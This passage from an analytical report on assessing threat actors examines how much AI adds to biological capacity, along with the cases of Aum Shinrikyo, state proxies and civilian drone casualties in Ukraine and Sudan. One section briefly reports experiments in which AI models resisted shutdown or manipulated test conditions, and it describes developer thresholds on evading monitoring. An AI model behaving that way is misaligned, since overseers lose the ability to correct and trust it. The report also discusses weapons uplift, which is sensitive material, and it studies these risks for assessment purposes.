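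Zhang compares this with the ratings that investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records. Researchers found that the correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies rated different things. Asking every AI developer to fill in the same six attributes would show where they disagree about which people to worry about, though it would not resolve those disagreements. The danger is that companies would test only the profiles they had published. Zhang reduces this problem by allowing a profile to cover a range of tiers, but an attacker could still have a combination of strengths that nobody tested.

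The largest gap is that the companies for which Zhang wrote the taxonomy had mostly published no description of the attackers they had in mind. These companies are major developers of downloadable models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### What AI can and cannot supply

AI can most easily replace the attributes of an actor that consist of information. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace scarce specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Without such a model, a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. If a model reached the threshold, a lack of prior domain knowledge would limit a well-funded team much less. AI can also help with planning, which matters to people who know their field but have never organised a project.

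AI can replace some labour, especially work done on computers. One of OpenAI's cyber tiers is for models that remove the bottlenecks preventing small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. With such a model, a gang of seven could do work that used to take thirty. A group with no good hackers could also buy some of the skill it lacks. Zhang cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when the testers paid for more computation.

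AI can supply knowledge more easily than it can replace laboratories or materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. The Federation of American Scientists similarly expects AI to lower the informational barriers in biology while the experimental ones remain significant. The barriers to nuclear weapons are higher still, because a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary information is secret. Controlled trials can measure how much knowledge a model adds, but an assessor has to establish separately whether the actor has facilities in which to use it.

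AI may reduce the number of accomplices an actor needs, which would lower the risk of exposure even though AI cannot make an accomplice loyal or stop one from talking to the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a group has an independent 5% chance of giving it away. If AI let four people do the work of twelve, the group's chance of exposure would fall from 46% to 19%.

Discipline also limits how much a model can help. A model can write a careful plan, but the group's members still have to follow it, admit their mistakes and keep working when they are bored or frightened. These limits could weaken as machines take over more physical work. OpenAI's highest biological tier includes models that can complete a project through connected equipment without human intervention. Such a model would reduce the need for people with practical skills, but the actor would still need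 access to the equipment.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and results

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, had money, scientists and its own laboratories. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

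The attack was terrible, but it killed far fewer people than the sect's spending would suggest. Zhang estimates from Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, that the sect's nerve agent programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. That is more than 75 times the cost of the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. On Zhang's scale, Aum would be in the top tier for money and time, and near the top for most of the other categories. An assessor who looked only at the tiers would have put it close to a state programme and expected far more deaths.

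The sect's biological programme was even less successful. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that the sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and attempted attacks that year, which went unnoticed because the product was harmless. A further attempt in 1993 injured nobody.

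Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used insiders' accounts in *Aum Shinrikyo* to examine the sect's difficulties. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, as saying that biological work takes "a hands-on feel", which appropriately trained chemists needed less in their own field. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the actor's scientists have done the particular kind of work the project requires. Simply counting scientists or degrees can be very misleading.

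The Tokyo attack nevertheless changed expectations. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. They had good evidence that some people wanted to carry out such an attack, but they seem to have given too little weight to how hard it would be.

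Aum Shinrikyo's failure offers only limited reassurance about what a similar group could do now. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there are very few cases to learn from, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect. Aum also failed before AI models could help it troubleshoot. OpenAI's framework lists accurate troubleshooting help as a sign that a model could assist novices. Such help would not have given the sect hands-on skill, but it might have corrected some of its errors.

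### Proxies, contractors and sponsors

Many states work through intermediaries, although the profiles so far treat each actor as separate. The Federation of American Scientists lists state-backed proxies, private contractors, volunteer networks and loosely affiliated technical communities, all long familiar in cyber operations. A government may use such intermediaries, or ordinary commercial tools, so that it can deny involvement. Armed groups and criminals can also benefit from capabilities that a state developed.

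Assessors can miss what a state and a group it sponsors could do together if they assess each separately, but they would exaggerate the group's capacity if they credited it with everything the state owns. Zhang's infrastructure tiers may help avoid both errors because they separate facilities that an actor controls from those it uses with someone else's permission. The same distinction applies to money, training and information.

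Suppose a militia has 60 members, its own trucks and $200,000, and a neighbouring state gives it training, drone parts and satellite images. If the state withdraws its support, the images stop immediately and the parts run out over the following months, but the training remains. The assessor should therefore profile the militia and the sponsor separately, then record what the sponsor supplies and how soon losing each item would affect the militia. This also helps to identify what outside pressure could achieve. Pressure on the sponsor might cut off the images within a day, but the trained fighters would still know how to fly drones.

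Contractors can raise a state's capacity in the same way. The ministry in the table has little skill with AI, but it could hire a company that has plenty. Its profile might then change if the company withdrew, went bankrupt or came under sanctions. A government can also support ransomware gangs without paying them or giving them orders, because declining to arrest them gives them a safe place to work.

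Several actors may also share one operation. Zhang describes a standard vocabulary for exchanging information about cyber threats, which has separate labels for sponsors, directors, people who run the infrastructure and people who write the malicious software. These actors may have different aims. A sponsor might want to frighten a neighbouring government, while the fighters it pays want revenge on a particular village. If the assessor records only the sponsor's aims, the assessment will underestimate the risk to the village.

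### Inferring intent

Zhang's six attributes do not include intent, so an assessor has to add it and estimate it separately for each kind of harm. A ransomware gang may be willing to close a hospital for money but have no wish to start an epidemic. The ministry in the table may intend to detain thousands of people without planning to kill any.

Assessors usually infer intent from an actor's statements, past actions and apparent preparations, all of which can mislead. Groups make threats to attract recruits or frighten opponents, and some of the most dangerous keep quiet. Preparations can be ambiguous, since equipment such as a gene-editing kit also has legitimate uses. Past attacks are better evidence, which is why the Belfer cyber index relies on them heavily, but they help only if somebody noticed them. In 1991, an analyst would have found no record of biological attacks by Aum, although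 the sect had already attempted them.

Intent also changes. According to The Strategist, Aum turned to more violent methods because it failed to win influence through elections, so an estimate of its intent made before the vote would soon have been out of date. An assessor should date any judgement of intent and say what would change it, such as an electoral defeat, a new leader or the loss of a sponsor.

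AI also makes intent harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists describes how software that recommends courses of action can influence what its users see as urgent or feasible. An attack may then reveal less about what the leaders originally wanted. Outsiders may also assume the worst about a rival's AI systems and mistake a malfunction for a decision.

A group that wants to hurt civilians may not want to use a new weapon to do it. Most terrorist groups have kept to guns, knives and explosives, and the evidence behind Zhang's tiers helps to explain why. Nearly all the European plots cost little, and about half of the American ones took roughly three months or less to plan. Aum took about five years to get from its first weapons laboratory to the Tokyo attack. A group that wants quick results has little reason to start such a programme, especially when it may fail and the group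 already has rifles.

Groups are more likely to adopt a new technology when they can buy it cheaply, learn it quickly and see that it works. Small drones meet all three conditions, and both armed groups and criminal organisations have adopted them. Some groups will also accept years of expense and failure because a particular weapon fits their beliefs or ambitions. Aum did, and its persistence suggests that assessors should not assume difficulty alone will deter every group. These explanations rest on many cases of ordinary weapons and few of advanced ones, so they are a reasonable guide to what most groups will do but a much weaker one to the rare group that might do the most harm.

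AI could change this calculation by making a new weapon quicker to develop or less likely to fail. This would not give anyone a reason to want the weapon, but people seldom make serious plans to do things they believe are impossible. An increase in capacity can therefore sometimes lead people to plan for what they had previously only wished to do. Assessors should review their estimates of both capacity and intent when a technology becomes much easier to use.

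### AI systems as actors

Some researchers propose treating an autonomous AI system as a possible threat actor because, as the Federation of American Scientists explains, the same harmful steps might help systems achieve very different goals. In controlled experiments, some models have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of a test. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings that encouraged such behaviour, and that they do not establish how often it would occur in ordinary use. Developers have nevertheless begun to plan for the possibility. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring, and Google tracks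 a similar level of stealth and awareness of its surroundings. Zhang's attributes were designed for people and fit such a system badly, because it has no members to recruit and its money and equipment are mostly whatever its owner lets it use. A more useful profile would resemble one for an employee with access to a bank's vault. It would cover what the system is allowed to access, what it can do unsupervised, how it has behaved in tests, and how quickly someone would notice a problem and cut off its access.

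## Measuring how much AI adds to biological capacity

An actor's profile records what the actor already knows about biology, but an assessor also has to estimate how much more the actor could do with an AI model. This is difficult because a model can outscore professors in an exam and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It comes from knowledge benchmarks, experts who probe the models, and controlled trials with people.

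### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and is easy to repeat on each new model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Companies used to argue that a model was safe to release if it knew less than the experts, because it could hardly replace them. METR points out that this argument no longer works, because models now beat experts on most of these tests, although a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

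Benchmarks also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It found that many tasks were uninformative and that recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Answering questions well also doesn't show that a model can complete a task. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found stronger performance on biology questions, but the models it tested still struggled to complete a design task from beginning to end.

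In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can find dangerous abilities that no benchmark covers. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that probing alone cannot establish whether a model would regularly help non-experts more than the tools they already have. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

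A controlled trial addresses this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. Researchers often express the result as a ratio:

Relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

Relative uplift, the ratio of success rates with and without AI, can mislead when reported without the rates themselves. In an invented example, 2 in 100 novices succeed at a task without AI and 6 in 100 succeed with it. The relative uplift is 3, but only 4 more novices in 100 succeed. On an easier task, AI might raise the number from 30 to 60 in 100. The relative uplift is then only 2, but 30 more novices in 100 succeed.

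Trials come closest to the situation of a real actor, though their participants are law-abiding volunteers who stop when the study ends. The trials are also slow. The largest laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off.

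Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled a workflow for producing a virus. They worked alone, without written procedures, and had to work out which materials they needed. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered whether a participant completed the three core tasks as their main measure.

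| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Outside forecast for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in any single task across all participants. Still, people who used the models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may also have lowered the success rate.

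So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence against the very large effects that many experts had expected, but it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The artificial conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks, and a real group would also have to find materials, equip a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project. But a real group could practise for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask a friend for help, none of which participants were allowed to do.

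The trial also did not test any model released after August 2025, which excludes Claude Fable 5 and all other 2026 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial also did not test experts, groups, or AI connected to specialised biological software or automated laboratories. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

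Even if a repeat of the trial found a much larger effect, the danger to civilians would not rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a forecast, but an actor who overcame one obstacle would probably meet others.

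### Why computer tasks give different results

Earlier tests of planning found small effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

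Results are very different when people answer hard biology questions at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

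Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so better models cannot explain much of the gap between 1.4 and 4.16. The tasks also differed, since Zhang and colleagues graded answers while Hong and colleagues graded laboratory results. The fourfold figure covers only work that a person can do on a screen, so an assessor should not apply it to an entire biological project.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. If people become better at using AI, or learn when to let it work without their input, their capacity could increase without any new model.

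People with some training in biology may be a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that those with basic university training may benefit more from AI, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The little evidence about real users also concerns trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that raised concerns about weapons. These are far too few to estimate how common such use is, but they are a reason to run trials with experts as well as novices. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

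### The tacit knowledge debate

The most common reason for doubting that AI adds much to biological capacity is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. Aum Shinrikyo's failures in biology support this view. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which covers a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the similar premise that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it.

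In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this objection creates a false sense of security, because much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words and models can therefore supply it. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the laboratory guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

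Brent and McKelvey's evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a model could give accurate guidance to people who knew how to judge it. Their conversations with the models don't establish that a novice could obtain the same guidance and carry it out. The bomb is also an imperfect comparison, since Danzig thought that chemists needed less hands-on feel than biologists. Active Site's novices had newer models than those Brent and McKelvey tested, and 73 of 77 still did not finish the core tasks.

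A stronger reply is that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, rank these skills in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. The easiest are manual techniques, which people can learn in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks or months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

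Each year, 7,500 students take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. This is evidence that basic skills are learnable, though these students often have teachers and a secretive group might not. The trial offers better evidence, because more than half of the people with only the internet completed the cell-growing task, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

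Some participants in the trial also failed because they used the wrong materials or method, rather than because they lacked hand skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the notebooks and chat records of participants who had access to AI models, focusing on one task that began with a choice of materials. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of that smaller group, so the practical part of the task was probably easier than it first appeared.

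Many of the errors came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of the most serious ones, and that the older models handled badly written questions worse. Repeating the study with current models might therefore show more uplift, but not necessarily a great deal, because 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful or able than the rest.

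Tacit knowledge still matters, but it seems more useful for an assessor to estimate how much time and practice each actor would need to acquire it than to treat it as a permanent barrier. A lone attacker who wants results in a month may be unable to acquire it, but a group with a private laboratory, a year to work and one member with the right experience may not find it much of an obstacle.

### Newer trials and developers' decisions

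Before this debate is settled, developers have to decide whether to release their models. Their thresholds, described with the actor profiles above, mostly concern help to novices with known weapons or to skilled teams with new ones. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold involves choosing a comparison and deciding how large a difference matters.

Gupta and colleagues describe both choices in a pre-release study of an Amazon model. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In the biological part, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Some planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with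 the model's help.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. A statistically significant improvement from 5 to 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 would not have counted. The model gave no material uplift in biology by this rule. Experts judged that 19% of the biological plans written with its help contained expert-quality instruction, compared with 69% of the chemical plans.

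Only the radiological part met the rule. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters before broader release, and in a second test the model no longer crossed the thresholds. The study is much larger than earlier planning trials, but nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of what would have worked.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in a small planning trial with novices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the results were not statistically significant and covered a single pathogen, and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is reasonable for a company assessing what its own release would add, but less suitable for judging what an actor can now do, because small gains can accumulate across releases. If ten successive releases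 each raised novices' success rate by 10% over the previous release, each increase might not look alarming on its own, but the final rate would be about 2.6 times the original.

Anthropic has been more cautious about its own models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the company's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

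These decisions are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a company may add safeguards when it cannot rule out serious help, while a trial is designed to detect an effect large enough to measure. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to develop. It also proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check the faster tests. METR acknowledges that this schedule suits only models that companies can withdraw after release, which excludes downloadable ones.

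An assessor also needs to distinguish a model's ability from an actor's access to it. Active Site removed the safety classifiers, so its participants had help that ordinary customers might not get. However, 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards.

### Scoring specialised biological tools

Besides language models, researchers in biology use specialised AI tools, trained on biological data, to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. Novices can't operate most of these tools, so a trial with novices would reveal little about them. Researchers have scored the tools themselves instead.

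RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the misuse risk of AI-enabled biological tools in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They defined eight categories of tool, ranging from vaccine design to laboratory automation, and found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts. They narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, then to 57 that represented a range of tasks and designs. They scored the 57 on capabilities relevant to misuse and on maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

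Thirteen tools were rated red, meaning that action is recommended, and 15 were rated amber, meaning that they need follow-up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source, and their makers cannot withdraw those. Safeguards appear to be rare across the field. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that 3% of 375 biological tools had any.

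The 13 red tools make up 23% of the 57 finalists, but the share among all biological tools could be different. The researchers chose the finalists because they were advanced and varied, and did not score the other 1,074 tools in the same way. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it rated. Publishing the names could help people who want to misuse the tools, but withholding them prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

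The scores also go out of date quickly, since most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that will automatically search for new tools, screen them and send the most important ones to experts. A public website will carry summaries, and trusted governments will see more detail. Developers will be able to enter a tool's features into a calculator and get an estimate of its risk.

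The Global Risk Index rates tools without specifying who is using them, which is its largest gap for an assessor. A scoring tool that RAND published in February 2026 comes closer to filling that gap. According to Think Tank Weekly, it rates the severity of the harm a biological tool could contribute to against the capability an actor would need to use it. Suppose one biological tool scores 9 out of 10 for severity but requires a team of specialists, while another scores 5 and requires one biology graduate. The first deserves more attention in an assessment of a state programme, but it doesn't matter in an assessment of a lone graduate, who could use only the second.

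### AI agents that operate the tools

AI agents can lower the capability an actor needs to use a biological tool, even if the tool itself doesn't change. An agent is an AI system that can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. It might choose a biological tool, prepare the data, run the tool and explain the results in ordinary language. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon send their biology questions to agents that use a set of specialised tools.

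*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two possible effects of combining AI agents with biological tools. Agents could make existing tools easier to use for people who lack the expertise. They could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping skilled actors do things that neither the agents nor the tools would allow alone. The Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, because separate tests could miss abilities that depend on both. It also thinks safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own.

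There is already evidence that agents can do some of this work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that required both biology and programming. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and documented procedures, and worse where a task required new reasoning. This suggests that, for now, agents do more to make existing expertise widely available than to extend what the most capable experts can do, though the study covered only three tasks, all done on computers.

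If one graduate with an AI agent can now use the hypothetical tool that once required a team of specialists, its severity score stays at 9 but many more actors can use it. An assessor would have to revise the profile of every actor that had been limited mainly by a lack of specialists. Those actors would still need a laboratory, materials and people able to do the practical work. The Forum notes that automated laboratories that accept outside work could reduce that obstacle too, and an actor's capacity might then depend on how carefully the laboratory checks its customers.

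## Measuring drone capacity and its toll on civilians

Evidence about drones comes from wars, in which armies and armed groups have used them to kill thousands of civilians, whereas evidence about AI and biology comes mostly from tests with volunteers. An assessor can therefore estimate an actor's drone capacity from the recorded harm. This takes some care, because the number of casualties also depends on how often the actor chooses to attack and how many people are within reach.

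### The record in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts casualties from short-range drones separately from those caused by other weapons. Operators of these drones watch live video and can follow a moving car or a single person. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the mission reported that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. They caused very few casualties in 2022, but by early 2025 they were one of the main causes of civilian death and injury in the country.

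Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same period of 2025, according to Farge (2026) in *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*. Civilian casualties from these drones rose by 65%, while those from all weapons rose by 37%.

The monthly figures peak in July. The February and June figures in the table come from updates by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, the first from UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) and the second from OHCHR, the UN human rights office. The July figures come from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, and the September figures come from Ardent's *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). The October figures come from the mission's own *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

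| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 29% |
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

Short-range drones caused 684 deaths and 4,002 injuries in the first half of the year plus July, September and October. These figures exclude August and long-range drones, which the UN groups with missiles. Missiles and long-range drones together killed 177 civilians in October, more than twice as many as short-range drones did.

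The drones have also deprived people of essential services. By April 2025, they had attacked ambulances and emergency workers at least 29 times. Some villages no longer received bread because drones kept attacking the delivery lorries, and others lost their bus service. In August 2024, an aid organisation stopped distributing water, bread and gas in one area after a drone killed two of its workers.

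### The record in Sudan

The UN has confirmed an even higher number of drone deaths in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. At least 2,230 civilians died in the conflict between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes, according to *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), a UN press release carried by allAfrica. Both sides carried out such strikes. In the first half of the year, the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.

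The attacks have also reached people far from the fighting. Between 20 October and 4 November, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the Rapid Support Forces hit electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 states. The resulting blackouts interrupted surgery, dialysis and clean water supplies, and millions of people faced power cuts or fuel shortages.

The strikes continued on 22 November, when drones killed four civilians in Khartoum and damaged a UN building with staff inside, according to Xinhua's *Drone strikes in Sudan threaten humanitarian operations* (2026). Two days later, drones killed 19 civilians in two cities in Blue Nile state, according to Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese human rights group cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone Strikes Kill 19 Civilians in Southeastern Sudan* (2026). The group blamed the Rapid Support Forces.

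### How the UN verifies and attributes attacks

UN investigators count a case when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened, a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. For its reports on Sudan, OHCHR checks information against multiple independent sources. For *Deadly Drones*, the Ukraine mission visited places near the front and interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and local officials. It also geolocated more than 100 online videos filmed by Russian drones.

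The resulting counts are minimums, because the UN leaves out cases it has not yet confirmed, and it confirms some cases late. The mission first put the toll for July 2025 at 286 killed and 1,388 injured, as Good Morning America reported at the time. A year later, the figures for the same month had risen to 312 and 1,482, a 9% increase in deaths, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The highest number of civilian Ukrainian casualties in July* (2026). UN Ukraine gave 274 deaths for May 2026, and a month later that figure had risen to 282. An assessor who compares last month's count with one from a year ago will probably underestimate the increase, because investigators have had much longer to work on the older cases.

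Lack of access is a larger problem. The mission verified 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine in October 2026. Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed there and 59 in Russia, but the mission could not verify most of these claims. The true figure for occupied territory could be between 12 and 90, or outside that range. Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89% of the drone casualties that the mission verified up to April 2025. Russian drones seem very likely to have caused most of the harm, but the exact percentage partly reflects where investigators could go.

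To attribute an attack to one side, investigators must establish where the drone came from or who flew it. In Ukraine, the front line helps a great deal because a short-range drone can fly only about 30 kilometres from its operator. Videos can also help. Some channels that posted Russian drone footage announced that any vehicle in certain areas was a legitimate target, but the mission could not establish who ran those channels or whether the announcements reflected Russian military policy. It had no comparable footage from Ukrainian drones because nobody had published any.

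Strikes are harder to attribute in Sudan, where both sides fly drones far beyond the front lines. Residents of Blue Nile confirmed drone strikes to Reuters, but witnesses on the ground may not be able to tell who launched the drones. The UN's total of 1,630 deaths includes deaths from both sides' strikes, so it cannot be used to measure either side's capacity.

Proving that an attack was deliberate takes still more evidence. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) examined drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River and traced them to Russian military units. It concluded that Russian authorities had coordinated actions to drive civilians from their homes, partly through repeated drone attacks. In an earlier paper on Kherson, *They are hunting us*, the commission found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and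 that their main purpose was to spread terror. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians. An assessor can use findings like the commission's as evidence of intent, which a casualty count alone cannot provide.

### Why casualties are an imperfect measure of capacity

A simple formula separates the things that a casualty count mixes together:

Casualties = attacks launched × share that hit civilians × casualties per attack that does

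In a hypothetical example, one force can launch 1,000 drone attacks a month but launches only 300. One in ten hits civilians and causes two casualties, for a total of 60. A second force can launch only 200 attacks a month and launches them all. Half hit civilians, again causing two casualties each, for a total of 200. The second force has a fifth of the first one's capacity but causes more than three times as many civilian casualties.

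Kherson shows how quickly drone use can change. The UN recorded 458 civilian casualties there from all weapons in July 2026 and 111 in October. The UN mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain the fall. During the ceasefire, the mission documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, although mines continued to hurt people. The drones and their operators presumably still existed, so the lower toll probably did not reflect lower capacity.

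The Sudanese figures have swung even more. Drones killed at least 880 civilians between January and April, or about 220 a month, according to Sudan Tribune's *Drones killed 880 Sudanese civilians in four months, says UN rights chief* (2026). The total for the first half of the year was at least 1,120, which leaves about 120 a month for May and June. Deaths surged in October, when the UN documented at least 306 from drone strikes in three weeks, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026). If all of those people were civilians, the average from July to September was about 70 a month.

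These swings more likely reflect decisions about when and where to attack than a two-thirds fall in the two sides' capacity followed by a more than fourfold rise. Chance is probably a factor too, since a single strike on a crowded market can kill dozens of people. Outside pressure may also matter. In Dabanga's *Int'l pressure had temporary positive effect in North Kordofan* (2026), a senior UN official says it helped temporarily around the city of El Obeid, though the situation there remained critical.

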